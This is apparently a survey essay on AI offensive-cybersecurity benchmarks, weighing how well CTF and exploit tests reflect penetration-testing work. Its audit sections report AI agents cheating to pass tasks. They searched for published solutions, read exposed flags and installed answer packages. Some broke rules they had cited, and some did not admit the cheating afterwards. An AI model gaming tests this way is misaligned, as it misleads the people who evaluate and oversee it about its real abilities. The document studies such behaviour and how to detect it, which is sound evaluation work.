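| Repairing the flaw | BountyBench, CyberGym-E2E |

The entry on damage is the most worrying. Two of CVE-Bench's eight goals are to make the website unresponsive and to change as much of its database as possible. These goals make sense in a study of what a criminal's agent could do, but pursuing either on a client's live website would probably break the rules of engagement. A developer who tuned an agent to score well on CVE-Bench could be training it to cause the damage that clients most fear.

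A few tests reward care. CAIBench includes contests in which each agent attacks its opponents' services while patching its own and keeping them running. Agents succeeded in 20% to 40% of those scenarios and scored about 70% on knowledge questions. CAIBench's designers, who work for a company that builds security agents, say they cannot yet guarantee that benchmarks match the demands of security jobs.

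It is hard to score fairly how well a model judges a flaw's importance. Wang and colleagues found that two models tested on ExploitGym, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, often gave up early because they judged a flaw impossible to exploit. They may sometimes have been right, since the team does not have a working exploit for every task. Knowing that a flaw is harmless would help a company decide what to patch first, but ExploitGym gives a model zero for that conclusion whether it was correct or the model gave up too easily.

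GPT-5.5 captured the flag in 210 of the 898 tasks but received credit for only 120, because in the other 90 it got in through a different flaw from the one in the task. This rule makes sense for Wang and colleagues, who want to measure how dangerous a particular flaw is. But a penetration tester who found another way in would report it, and the client would be right to count it as a success.

### Why break-ins dominate

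The simplest reason to use CTFs as benchmarks is that a program can check a flag automatically, as Shao and colleagues point out. A risk rating or a report to the board has no single correct answer, so someone has to pay experts to read it, and the experts will sometimes disagree. Testing ten models on 1,000 such tasks would produce 10,000 reports for them to read.

A program can check whether a repair stops the old attack and whether the software still passes its own tests, but it can't easily judge whether the repair will be hard to maintain. These checks may be why repairs have entered benchmarks sooner than reports have. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026) covers both finding flaws and writing patches, and says it was meant to support defence as well as measure attacks.

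Tasks that can be marked automatically can also be used to train models. Shao and colleagues note that a model can attempt a CTF repeatedly and learn from its successes. If developers train models this way, the models should improve fastest on the tasks that are easiest to mark, which are also the tasks that benchmarks contain. An agent's scores could then rise faster than its usefulness in the rest of the job.

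Material for break-in tasks is also easier for benchmark designers to get. Competition organisers publish their puzzles, and CVEs, the catalogued records of known software vulnerabilities, are public by design. A real penetration-testing report describes a client's weaknesses, so the testing firm has good reason to keep it secret.

Many designers also want to measure danger, and their choice of tasks is sound for that purpose. Wang and colleagues write that higher ExploitGym scores reflect stronger exploitation abilities or risks, and not necessarily better models. Criminals do not need to agree on a scope or write a report recommending repairs, so a measure of danger can leave out these parts of a security professional's job. Leaving them out is a problem only when someone uses the same score to decide whether an agent would help a professional.

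Benchmarks also leave out noise, such as other users, unrelated faults and staff who might respond to an attack, because researchers want each agent to face the same conditions. Competition puzzles are especially tidy. Zhang and colleagues say that a typical capture-the-flag (CTF) puzzle has a few files with tens to hundreds of lines of code, while a real system can have hundreds of thousands of files. CyberGym is much closer to reality in size, with an average of 1,117 files and about 390,000 lines per task. But an agent that can search a large codebase may still struggle on a network where many of the strange things it sees are harmless configurations that an administrator set up years ago.

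### Are the puzzles harder than real attacks?

Some practitioners think that benchmarks test the wrong kind of difficulty. In *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index* (2026), Adrian Sanabria argues that real attacks are much simpler than most CTFs. Criminals want easy money, and they can still get it by exploiting flaws that have been public for years. An agent that solves an elite cryptography puzzle may therefore have shown a skill that few intruders, or testers who imitate them, need.

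Missotten and colleagues cite industry reports that intruders often get in through known flaws, stolen passwords and phishing. Sanabria prefers tests like the one from the consulting firm Booz Allen, part of which takes place on a Windows network where the agent tries to gain control of the whole domain. Sanabria thinks most companies that get attacked have simple Microsoft networks, so the design covers many real targets. But Sanabria complains that the published results leave out what the runs cost. Sanabria also assumes that nobody was defending the network.

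One argument for choosing hard tasks is that professionals need the most help with the hardest part of their work. Many people can run a scanner, but few can turn a browser crash into a working exploit. Wang and colleagues write that exploitation remains difficult even for human researchers after decades of study. They also write that defenders need working exploits to judge how severe a flaw is, decide which patches should come first and check whether a protection works. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) adds that researchers use exploits to develop patches and test security tools.

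Sanabria's argument is strong for someone who tests ordinary office networks, where an old password is often enough to get in, while the reply has in mind a vulnerability researcher who works on browsers or operating systems, and is strong for that job. There is some direct evidence that CyberGym is relevant to such researchers, since its designers' work also led to the discovery of 34 previously unknown flaws. A cryptography puzzle from a weekend contest is less clearly relevant to either job.

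The reply also depends on the assumption that the rare skill limits how much experts get done. If a tester spends most of the week on scoping calls, false alarms and writing reports, an agent that is very good at writing exploits may save very little time.

### What a faster break-in does for the whole job

A short calculation puts a limit on that saving. Suppose AI makes a share *p* of the job *s* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, the unchanged part still takes 1 − *p* and the faster part now takes *p*/*s*. The job as a whole becomes faster by this factor:

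$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

The formula is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains from extra processors. If a tester spends a fifth of a 40-hour job breaking in (*p* = 0.2) and an agent makes this part ten times faster, those eight hours shrink to 48 minutes. The other 32 hours remain, so the whole job takes 32.8 hours and is only 1.22 times faster.

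A better agent hardly changes the result. If the break-in took no time at all, the job would still take 32 hours, for a speed-up of 1.25. The share of the job that the agent helps with matters much more:

| Share of the job made faster | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 80% | 1.67 | 3.57 | 5.00 |

If break-ins take up a fifth of a penetration tester's time, an agent that does them instantly saves 20% of the total. An assistant that doubles the tester's speed on the other 80% of the job saves 40%, but a benchmark made up only of break-ins would rank the agent higher.

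If the tester also needs four hours to confirm the agent's findings, the job takes 36.8 hours and the speed-up falls to 1.09. If checking takes more than 7.2 hours, the tester would be faster without the agent.

The formula needs a real value for *p*, which a job-task analysis could supply. It also assumes that the tester does the same job, only faster. Suppose the tester ignores a suspicious crash because turning it into an exploit would take three weeks. Writing exploits like this one takes up none of the tester's time, so its *p* is zero and the formula predicts no gain. Yet an agent that did it overnight could uncover the most serious flaw in the network, which would improve the tester's report without shortening the work week.

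A shortage of one skill can also limit a firm's output. A firm might have ten general testers and one exploit specialist, with each client's test needing four days from a general tester and one day from the specialist. The general testers could handle 2.5 tests a day, but the specialist can handle only one, so the firm completes one a day. If an agent makes the specialist ten times faster, the firm can complete 2.5 tests a day. The labour on each test falls only from 5 days to 4.1, the same speed-up of 1.22 as before, but the firm's output rises by a factor of 2.5.

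That is the best case for hard benchmarks, and it depends on facts about the firm that no benchmark measures. If the general testers were already busy all week and the specialist had time to spare, the same agent would not increase the number of tests completed.

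## Audits of whether benchmark tasks were really solved

An agent gets the same point whether it broke into the practice machine or found a competitor's solution on the web. To tell the difference, someone has to read the transcript, which records every command the agent ran and its result. Transcripts often run to more than 100 messages, so auditors usually have a second language model read them first, and then the auditors check the doubtful cases themselves.

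### Dreadnode's audit of 22 models

In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on the 23 medium-difficulty puzzles in Cybench. Each agent had a web search tool and up to 30 minutes per puzzle. The team ran the full test once under each of three different instructions, producing 1,518 transcripts. A run counted as cheating if the agent searched for a solution to that particular puzzle, or looked for the flag in its own working environment instead of attacking the target. Looking up a general technique did not count.

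When the instructions did not mention cheating, the agents passed 210 of 506 runs, and 78 of those passes (37.1%) involved cheating. Removing the cheated passes lowered the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The only model that never cheated, an older one from DeepSeek, passed no runs. GPT-5.4 passed ten puzzles, only two of them without cheating. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 worked for more than 200 messages without cheating, then searched for the puzzle by name and found a published write-up that contained the trick it had missed.

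Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point drop to cheating. That probably overstates the effect, because it treats every cheated pass as a failure, and an agent that looked up an answer might have solved the puzzle without it. The runs with the other two instructions show how often this was so. The milder one told agents to solve the puzzle legitimately and not to search for the solution. The stricter one listed the banned actions and threatened automatic failure. Grok 4.20 barely acted under the milder instruction, so these totals cover the other 21 models, with 483 runs per row:

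| Instruction about cheating | Passes | Cheated passes | Clean passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 205 | 75 | 130 |
| Solve it legitimately | 204 | 30 | 174 |
| Cheating means automatic failure | 181 | 8 | 173 |

With the milder instruction, the agents passed almost as many puzzles as before, but 44 more of the passes involved no cheating. Much of the earlier cheating was evidently on puzzles that the agents could solve honestly. These models can solve about 36% of the puzzles honestly, and their raw pass rate was 42%, so cheating inflated their score by about 6 percentage points rather than 15.

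Simply discarding the cheated passes can also put the models in the wrong order. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each passed 19 puzzles when the instructions didn't mention cheating. Only eight of Opus 4.8's passes were clean, compared with 15 of GPT-5.5's, which makes GPT-5.5 look far better. But with the milder instruction, Opus 4.8 solved 20 cleanly and GPT-5.5 solved 17. Each model tried each puzzle only once per instruction, and Kouremetis and colleagues estimate that a model's total can vary by four by chance. The totals of 20 and 17 are therefore too close to rank the models, but Opus 4.8's rise from eight to 20 is well outside that range.

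On other puzzles, the agents did need the answer. In the runs without an instruction, they passed three cryptography puzzles a total of 20 times, cheating each time. The runs under the other two instruction settings added only one clean pass on these puzzles.

Stricter instructions also reduced the share of runs in which agents tried to cheat, from 33.0% to 18.6% and then to 8.5%. Under the strictest instruction, eight models still had at least one pass obtained by cheating, and in seven cases the agent referred to the rule in its reasoning and then broke it. A client about to sign rules of engagement might care more about those seven cases than about the score.

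### Why earlier audits found so much less

In late 2025, Hamin and Edelman searched old test logs at CAISI, the part of NIST that evaluates AI models. They found that agents had solved Cybench puzzles by cheating in 0.3% of the logs (four cases). On an in-house version of CVE-Bench, the figure was 4.8%. Agents sometimes knocked the target server offline by overloading it instead of using the particular flaw the task required. In April 2026, Stein, Brown and colleagues found 16 cheated runs among 464 successful ones on Cybench, or 3.4%.

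The rates differ partly because the auditors used different denominators. CAISI's percentages are shares of all runs, including failures. Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes are 37.1% of passes but 15.4% of all runs, and the 15.4% figure is still about 50 times CAISI's figure for Cybench.

The choice of puzzles also affects the measured rate of cheating. CAISI used all 40 Cybench puzzles, while Dreadnode left out the easiest and the hardest. Agents have little reason to look up a puzzle they can easily solve. Even among Dreadnode's 23 puzzles, five accounted for 40 of the 78 cheated passes. Without those five, 22% of the passes would have involved cheating, which is much lower but still far above 3.4%.

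Internet access probably explains more. CAISI's agents could reach the web through their general programming tools, and CAISI caught two models, o3 and GPT-5, finding solutions this way. Dreadnode's agents had a purpose-built search tool, and 96% of their cheating runs without an instruction involved the web. Lee, Bae and Yun (2026), in *CTFusion*, added web search to an existing agent, and its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.6% to 24.1%. The logs contained 71 cheating attempts, and in 63 of them the agent copied a flag from an outside source. Once, it installed the benchmark's own software package, which contained the answers. The experiment encouraged this behaviour to some extent, because the new prompt required the agent to start every puzzle with a web search.

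The auditors also defined cheating differently. Kouremetis and colleagues counted searching for the solution as cheating, even if the search returned nothing. Stein, Brown and colleagues required evidence that the agent had obtained a write-up or tampered with the tests. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, recommend a similarly strict standard for audits of agents in general. They call a score misleading only if a shortcut was available, the agent used it and the grader gave credit for the result. Some of Dreadnode's 78 cheated passes might not meet that standard.

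Agents also try to cheat much less often when they have been told the rules. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, states the rules of each task and counts a run as cheating if the agent breaks them or goes outside the task's scope. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tested tried to cheat at least once. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the rates between 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and 14.1% for GPT-5.4. Those rates are close to Dreadnode's once its agents had instructions. For example, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 57% of Dreadnode's runs without an instruction, 30% with the milder instruction and 9% with the stricter one.

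The audits contradict each other less than their headline figures suggest. Hamin and Edelman measured how often older models succeeded by cheating across a whole set of logs, whereas Kouremetis and colleagues measured how often newer models with a search engine looked for answers when nobody had told them not to. The 37.1% figure is a reason for caution about any public benchmark run under those conditions, but it would be a poor estimate of cheating in a test with clear rules and no internet connection.

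### Where the flags came from

Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, checked where each flag first appeared in the transcript and whether the agent had attacked the target before that point. They ran six models on 240 puzzles from Cybench, InterCode-CTF, CTFTiny and a set from the training site Hack The Box. Two language models labelled the transcripts. Security researchers who judged a sample without seeing the labels agreed with 93.5% of those for genuine solutions and 86.7% of those for flags that had appeared without a demonstrated attack.

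The agents recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of them, the transcript showed a real attack. For another 10.9%, the model worked out the flag in its written reasoning, and a person checked the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support. That share was 8.6% on CTFTiny and 31.0% on Cybench.

Only 17 of the unsupported flags involved a web look-up or recall from memory. In 151 cases the flag was exposed, so the agent could read it without attacking anything. This differs from Dreadnode's audit, which makes sense because Milner and colleagues used an agent without a dedicated search tool. The benchmark's builders therefore have two problems to fix, since cutting off the internet would not help with flags exposed in the practice environment.

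One Cybench puzzle, robust-cbc, appears in both audits. All six models in Milner's study got its flag by reading it directly from the environment, so counting the puzzle in their scores would have wrongly credited them with a cryptographic attack. In Dreadnode's audit, none of 65 runs solved the puzzle cleanly.

When Milner and colleagues gave credit only for executed attacks, every model's score fell by between 17.4% and 22.6%. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean the same order. The correction also varied by collection, from 11.4% on CTFTiny to 29.8% on InterCode-CTF, so comparing raw scores from different collections is especially risky. Requiring an executed attack is too strict for some purposes, however, since a model that correctly works out a cipher in its reasoning has solved the puzzle.

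Milner and colleagues tested an automatic filter that looked for suspicious keywords in the command that first revealed the flag. It marked 28.2% of the flags from real attacks and 29.0% of the unsupported ones, so it would have been almost useless for correcting the scores. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one run and a shortcut in another, depending on what the agent did before it.

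### Old puzzles and live contests

An agent may also know the answer from its model's training. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated penetration testing, reports that in extreme cases the model invents a series of commands and results that ends in a memorised flag, without interacting with the practice machine. A live contest avoids this problem because nobody has published the solutions yet.

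Lee and colleagues entered agents in five live contests in 2025 and ran the same agents on 180 puzzles from NYU CTF Bench, which date from 2017 to 2023. They combined three models (GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) with two scaffolds, and allowed three attempts per puzzle at up to $3 each. The agents solved 14.4% of the old puzzles and 6.3% of the live ones. The difference could be due to leaked answers to the old puzzles or to the live puzzles being harder.

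To test for leakage, Lee and colleagues reran part of the experiment and told the agent not to use anything it already knew about the puzzle. With two of the models in one scaffold, the number of solutions fell from 49 to 35 out of 360. The same two agents had solved 13.6% of the old puzzles and 5.4% of the live ones, so the instruction closed a little less than half of the gap. Leakage may account for less than that, because the agent also had to rely only on its own reasoning, which might have kept it from using ordinary security knowledge. Also, if the runs were independent, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in ten.

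Lee and colleagues compared the contests' difficulty using their weights on the ranking site CTFtime, which reflect participation, placings and a community vote. The live contests averaged 39.6 and the old ones 31.6, so the live contests were harder by this measure, though the researchers call the two sets broadly comparable. The measure is crude because it rates whole contests rather than individual puzzles. Two of the live contests had weights of 55 and 69, while the other three were near 25.

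Other evidence also suggests that leakage only partly explains models' scores. *AICrypto* (2025) compared 85 cryptography puzzles that have official solutions online with 65 that don't. Models did no better on the puzzles with official solutions, and tended to do worse. This is not conclusive, because competitors may have published solutions to the other 65, and organisers may be more likely to explain hard puzzles. In Milner's study, reviewers traced only nine of the 1,056 flags to the model's memory. However, a model could remember the method rather than the flag, and the transcript would then look like an honest solution.

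Newer models have also done well on puzzles that they cannot have seen. *GPT-5 at CTFs* (2025) reports that GPT-5 finished 25th of 368 active teams at ASIS CTF, one of the year's top contests, and beat about 90% of the teams in two others. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) adds that the puzzles agents still fail to solve in live contests, such as those based on new mathematical cryptography, are of the same kinds as the hardest benchmark puzzles. If leaked answers were the main reason for high benchmark scores, the kinds of puzzles that agents find hardest would probably differ more between benchmarks and live contests.

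However, an agent can place high in a contest without a high success rate. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), the security company Alias Robotics reports that its agent had 30 of the 77 flags and ranked 22nd of 8,129 teams three hours into one contest, which it finished in 859th place.

Leakage probably explains some of the gap that Lee and colleagues found, and difficulty probably explains at least as much, but they say they cannot separate the two. A cleaner test would keep the security flaw and change everything around it. *Capture the Flags* (2026) does this by automatically rewriting the code of puzzles from Cybench and InterCode-CTF. A model that relies on memory should do worse on the new versions, but the rewriting also makes the code more complicated, so difficulty would still explain part of any drop.

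### Correcting the count

Auditors can remove passes that an agent did not earn, and they can also find failures that were not the agent's fault. AISI's researchers reviewed 6,390 transcripts for *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* and found refusals and faulty tools among the problems. Lee and colleagues found 21 puzzles in NYU CTF Bench that agents were bound to fail because of missing files or broken set-ups, and could rebuild only about half of them.

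Reading transcripts is laborious, but asking the agent whether it cheated is no substitute. In AISI's tests, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's written reasoning contained no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases. CAISI warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating.

Some newer benchmarks make the audit part of the scoring. Wang and colleagues explain that in ExploitGym, a second model reads the transcript of every apparent success and checks, among other things, whether the agent merely reproduced a known public exploit. *CyberBinGym* (2026) isolates the agent, restricts its outside access, and gives credit for a correct flag only after checking how the agent obtained it.

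Designers have to keep repeating these audits. Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, studied mostly programming benchmarks, where agents often found the reference solution in a project's stored history. Blocking one route sometimes left the same information reachable by another, so the team had to run new attempts and audit those too. Cheating rates also differed sharply between models. On one benchmark, Claude Fable 5 cheated on 73% of the tasks it passed, Fable 5.1 on 11% and GPT-6 Astra on none. The test conditions were not identical, but differences this large mean that an audit of an older model is weak evidence about a newer one.

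Readers of published scores often cannot correct them for cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed reports from the four AI developers in their study that evaluate cybersecurity skills, and none of the reports mentioned auditing those results for it. Anthropic, one of the four, reported near-perfect raw scores on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 and called the benchmark saturated. Raw scores cannot establish this, though it may well be true given how many puzzles newer agents solve without cheating.

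### Tuning to the test

A company can also raise its score without any cheating visible in a transcript. The security company Cobalt tuned its penetration-testing agents to XBEN, a public set of 104 web puzzles, by adjusting their prompts and specialisations and changing the condition for success. According to Cobalt's *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks*, the agents then solved 103 of the puzzles but got worse at testing real applications. Cobalt says it shelved that version.

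Cobalt publishes no figures for the decline and has a commercial interest in reporting it. The company sells a service that combines AI with human testers, and the story lets it advertise a nearly perfect score while telling customers to trust its experience over any score, including a competitor's. The decline is still plausible, because an agent tuned to find the single flaw planted in each XBEN puzzle may be poorly prepared for flaws that depend on what different users are allowed to see. Cobalt says these access-control problems are the second most common finding in its web tests and are not properly covered by the puzzles.

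All 103 solutions could pass the strictest audit even if the agents had become less useful to a client. An auditor can read the transcripts to check whether the agents solved each puzzle as its designers intended, without a search engine or exposed flags, but would need results from real applications to detect that decline.

Stricter rules can make a test less like the job. A penetration tester who finds an outdated server will look up published attacks on it, because clients don't want to pay for a week spent rediscovering one. Under strict rules, an agent that looks up a puzzle's published solution gets no credit. Denying credit is reasonable if the score is meant to predict performance on a client's own software, for which no write-up exists, but less so if most of the client's weaknesses are well-known flaws.

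If auditors read the transcripts of the vendor's 32 successful break-ins and reject four, the buyer has a more reliable figure of 28 out of 40 for the same practice machines. But *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) warns that success on isolated puzzles may not carry over to real engagements. The buyer needs a different test to find out whether it does.

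## Tests on simulated networks and unmodified software

Another weakness of isolated puzzles as a guide to real engagements is that the best models now solve nearly all of them. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks that AISI uses. Claude Mythos Preview later succeeded on them 73% of the time. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview took full control with only 18 of the 41 browser flaws, but OpenAI now reports a score of 100% for GPT-6 Astra.

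A saturated test can't show which of two good agents is better. Suppose two agents attack the same 40 practice machines and both break into 37 of them, the same 37 in each case. Only the other three machines can separate them. Even if one agent breaks into all three and the other into none, the difference could be luck. If a coin toss decided which agent broke into each machine, one agent or the other would get all three a quarter of the time.

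Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* shows the effect with real models. Irregular is a company that tests AI models' hacking skills, and it ran GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol on three collections of tests:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Single tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Single tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Single tasks: evading detection | 51% | 52% |
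| CyScenarioBench: whole attacks in many stages | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber: real products | 15% | 38% |

The newer model succeeded more than twice as often on the multi-stage attacks, though the top row alone shows only a slight improvement. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* argues that isolated tasks miss the uncertainty of a real campaign and the way its later stages depend on earlier ones. Irregular sells harder tests, so it has a commercial reason to say the old ones are no longer useful, but the results from AISI and OpenAI also support its argument.

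### AISI's simulated networks

AISI has responded to saturation by building larger cyber ranges. The Last Ones simulates an attack on a company network in 32 steps, which an expert would need an estimated 20 hours to complete. The steps form a chain, so an agent that gets stuck on one cannot reach the next. If an agent has the same chance *q* of getting through each step, its chance of finishing is

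$$P(\text{finish}) = q^{32}$$

An agent with a 90% chance of completing each step of a 32-step task finishes about 3% of the time. At 95% per step it finishes 19% of the time, and at 98%, 52%. Real steps are not equally hard, but this calculation shows why a modest gain in reliability can turn a model that almost never finishes into one that often does.

With the same computing budget, GPT-4o (2024) completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. Models got further with larger budgets, and the best single run reached step 22. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, the first version finished in three of ten attempts and a newer version in six of ten. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time, so those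 runs are weak evidence that the newer version is better.

The newer version also solved Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had completed this simulated attack on an industrial control system, even though it has only seven steps. The number of steps is therefore a poor measure of how hard a range is.

AISI deliberately built a way into both ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes The Last Ones as a small, weakly defended network and introduces a much harder one, Zero Energy, which has no planted route through it. Zero Energy represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC helped to review the design.

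The company has separate systems for its offices, its administrators and its researchers, each with its own accounts. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software on each computer that blocks suspicious activity), according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). An agent started with a connection to the network but no password, and was told only to obtain the credentials of the main administrator account in the research system.

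GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The agents formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behavior in its earlier ranges. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer", as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

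Zero Energy's success count was thus saturated the first time AISI used it, but the top two models still differed in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74% on this network. Because all twelve runs used the same network, AISI has a sample of only one for estimating the success rate on other companies' networks.

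### What survives the test conditions

AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. These safeguards are meant to stop the public from using a model for hacking. The results therefore show what the models can do, and roughly what a customer with unrestricted access could expect. A penetration tester with an ordinary subscription might get less help, because many of their requests look just like a criminal's and the model might refuse them.

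No security team was watching the network either. AISI says its earlier ranges lacked active defenders, defensive tooling and any penalty for setting off alerts. Zero Energy added automatic protection, but no person or AI system investigated the alarms it raised. So the test shows that a path existed and that the agents could follow it past the automatic protection, but not that they could have done so unnoticed for 15 hours.

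Defenders could make a large difference. Suppose each step of a 32-step attack has a 5% chance of alerting a team that would then shut the attack down. An agent that never fails a step would still finish only 19% of the time (0.95^32). Stealth may also be a weak point. In Irregular's tests, evasion was the only category of single tasks in which GPT-6 Astra did no better than its predecessor, and it failed about half the time.

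The lack of defenders matters a lot to a criminal hacker but less to a penetration tester, because the water company has agreed to the test and knows when it will happen, so the testers usually don't need to hide. Their absence is a serious gap only when the client is paying to find out whether its own staff would notice an intruder.

The test's most awkward flaw was a router that its builders had misconfigured. Zorz reports that this let the agents reach protected internal services directly, whereas AISI had intended them to break into the company's outward-facing machines first. The test therefore provides no evidence that the models could have got in the intended way, and calling a network with that flaw "hardened" is an overstatement. If every run used the same flaw, the 23 successes are less impressive than 23 separate discoveries would be.

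Part of the result still holds, and it may be the part most relevant to security professionals. An agent found a mistake in a network that AISI, SpecterOps and the NCSC had all reviewed and wanted to be secure. Clients hire penetration testers to find such mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol faced the same network and failed to reach the research system, so the mistake alone was not enough to get an agent there.

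Two other conditions made the simulated network easier to attack than a well-run company's. Its builders had turned off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because it did not work well in the simulation, and the machines lacked patches issued from September 2026 onwards. But the network also had no real users, cloud services or forgotten old servers. Intruders often get in with stolen passwords or through neglected systems, so it may have been harder to enter than a typical network. Nobody can tell from these runs whether the average company's network would take more or less time to break into.

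The comparison between models is least affected by all this, because all three were tested under the same conditions. Within a few months, OpenAI's models went from never solving this network to always solving it. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats that progress as changing the risks for every organisation. This is sensible for defenders, who have to plan for attackers that choose their own conditions. But the progress isn't evidence that the same models would make defenders' staff more productive. AISI did not even measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

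### FrontierCyber and its difficulty levels

Irregular's *FrontierCyber* describes tests on real products instead of a simulated company. The targets are mobile devices, databases, hosted services and networks, all with the defences they have in normal use. An agent receives a goal that a program can verify, such as changing data it should not be able to change. Irregular plants no flaws and doesn't tell the agent where to look. Some of the 226 tasks require a flaw that nobody has reported, while others can be solved by exploiting a known flaw in a realistic set-up.

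GPT-6 Astra solved 86 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular had sorted the tasks into four levels by how difficult it predicted they would be:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on hard tasks than on medium ones, possibly by chance. If the two levels were equally difficult and each contained half of the 226 tasks, a gap of nine points or more would occur about 15% of the time. The real levels are smaller, which makes a gap that large more likely to occur by chance. The result is therefore weak evidence that medium tasks are harder for the model.

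It would be just as rash to conclude that hard tasks are harder. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate was practically the same on easy, medium and hard tasks. Irregular's predictions may simply have been off, or the tasks may be hard for people for reasons that don't much affect a model. An expert might rate a task as hard because it means reading a huge amount of unfamiliar code, which a model can do overnight. Another task might look routine to an expert and defeat a model because it depends on an awkward piece of equipment. (In 2024, the time that human teams took on a Cybench puzzle was still a good guide to whether a model could solve it.)

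This makes the labels risky for a testing firm to plan with. A manager who gave GPT-6 Astra the easy and medium jobs and kept the hard ones for staff would be assigning it a group of tasks that it fails 70% of the time, while withholding another group on which it does at least as well.

The zero on elite tasks also deserves some caution. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 tasks, and its highest success rate at any level was 17%, so at least about 195 tasks must be below the elite level. That leaves at most about 30 elite tasks, and a model that failed all 30 could still have a true success rate of around one in ten. Irregular concludes that the model's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets.

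Unlike solved puzzles, some of the successes have value outside the test. GPT-6 Astra found a previously unknown flaw in a widely used database system, including its latest version, that let it run its own commands on the server. It found another that let a mobile app change or delete text messages it only had permission to read. Irregular is reporting the flaws to the organisations responsible, which can then repair them.

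Some tests, however, ran the products without their normal protections. In the browser test, Irregular had disabled the sandbox, which keeps a compromised web page away from the rest of the computer. GPT-6 Astra broke into the process that the sandbox normally confines, but a real attacker would have needed another flaw to escape the sandbox. Wang and colleagues also disabled standard protections in ExploitGym, and success rates dropped sharply when they turned them back on.

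### Low scores, and who gets tested

Only tests that models still often fail can measure further progress. These include FrontierCyber and a new edition of ExploitBench. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on the model's launch, reports that the model got a perfect score on the original ExploitBench and 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. It also reports a score of 42.4% on ExploitGym, where Mythos Preview had solved about 17% of the tasks.

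The commentary treats the drop from 100% to 39% as a measure of how much recent flaws matter. Leaked answers could contribute to the drop, but so could greater difficulty, since developers keep strengthening their browsers. Both factors could also affect Lee and colleagues' comparison of old puzzles with live contests.

All of these figures are for OpenAI's models. Irregular worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, and its published comparison covers only two OpenAI models. AISI's first results from Zero Energy also cover only OpenAI's models, though AISI expects to test other developers' models. A company can't use either test to choose between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and a low score for one model on a private test isn't evidence about a competitor's model that never took it.

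Keeping a test private prevents agents from looking up the answers. But outsiders also cannot audit the transcripts the way Milner and colleagues did with public puzzles, so readers have to trust the testers' own checks. AISI published its mistake with the router, which is a good reason to trust it, but the mistake also shows that experienced testers make errors of this kind.

### Scoring a target whose flaws are not all known

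Zero Energy and FrontierCyber set a single goal for each task. A penetration tester is supposed to report every serious weakness, and the client doesn't know in advance how many there are. Conde, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *From Controlled to the Wild*, propose a way to score agents on that job. Most of the team work at Ethiack, a Portuguese security company. Their protocol has five stages:

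1. Experts list the flaws they know of in the target, with a short description of each.
2. An agent tests the target and files its reports. A language model compares every report with every entry on the list and marks all plausible matches.
3. A program pairs reports with entries so that as many as possible have a partner, using each report and each entry only once.
4. A report with a partner is a true positive. A report that matched an entry but lost it to another report is a duplicate, and one that matched nothing is a false positive. An entry left without a partner is a missed flaw.
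5. From time to time, experts examine the new reports that matched nothing. If one describes a real flaw, they add it to the list and the program recalculates the scores.

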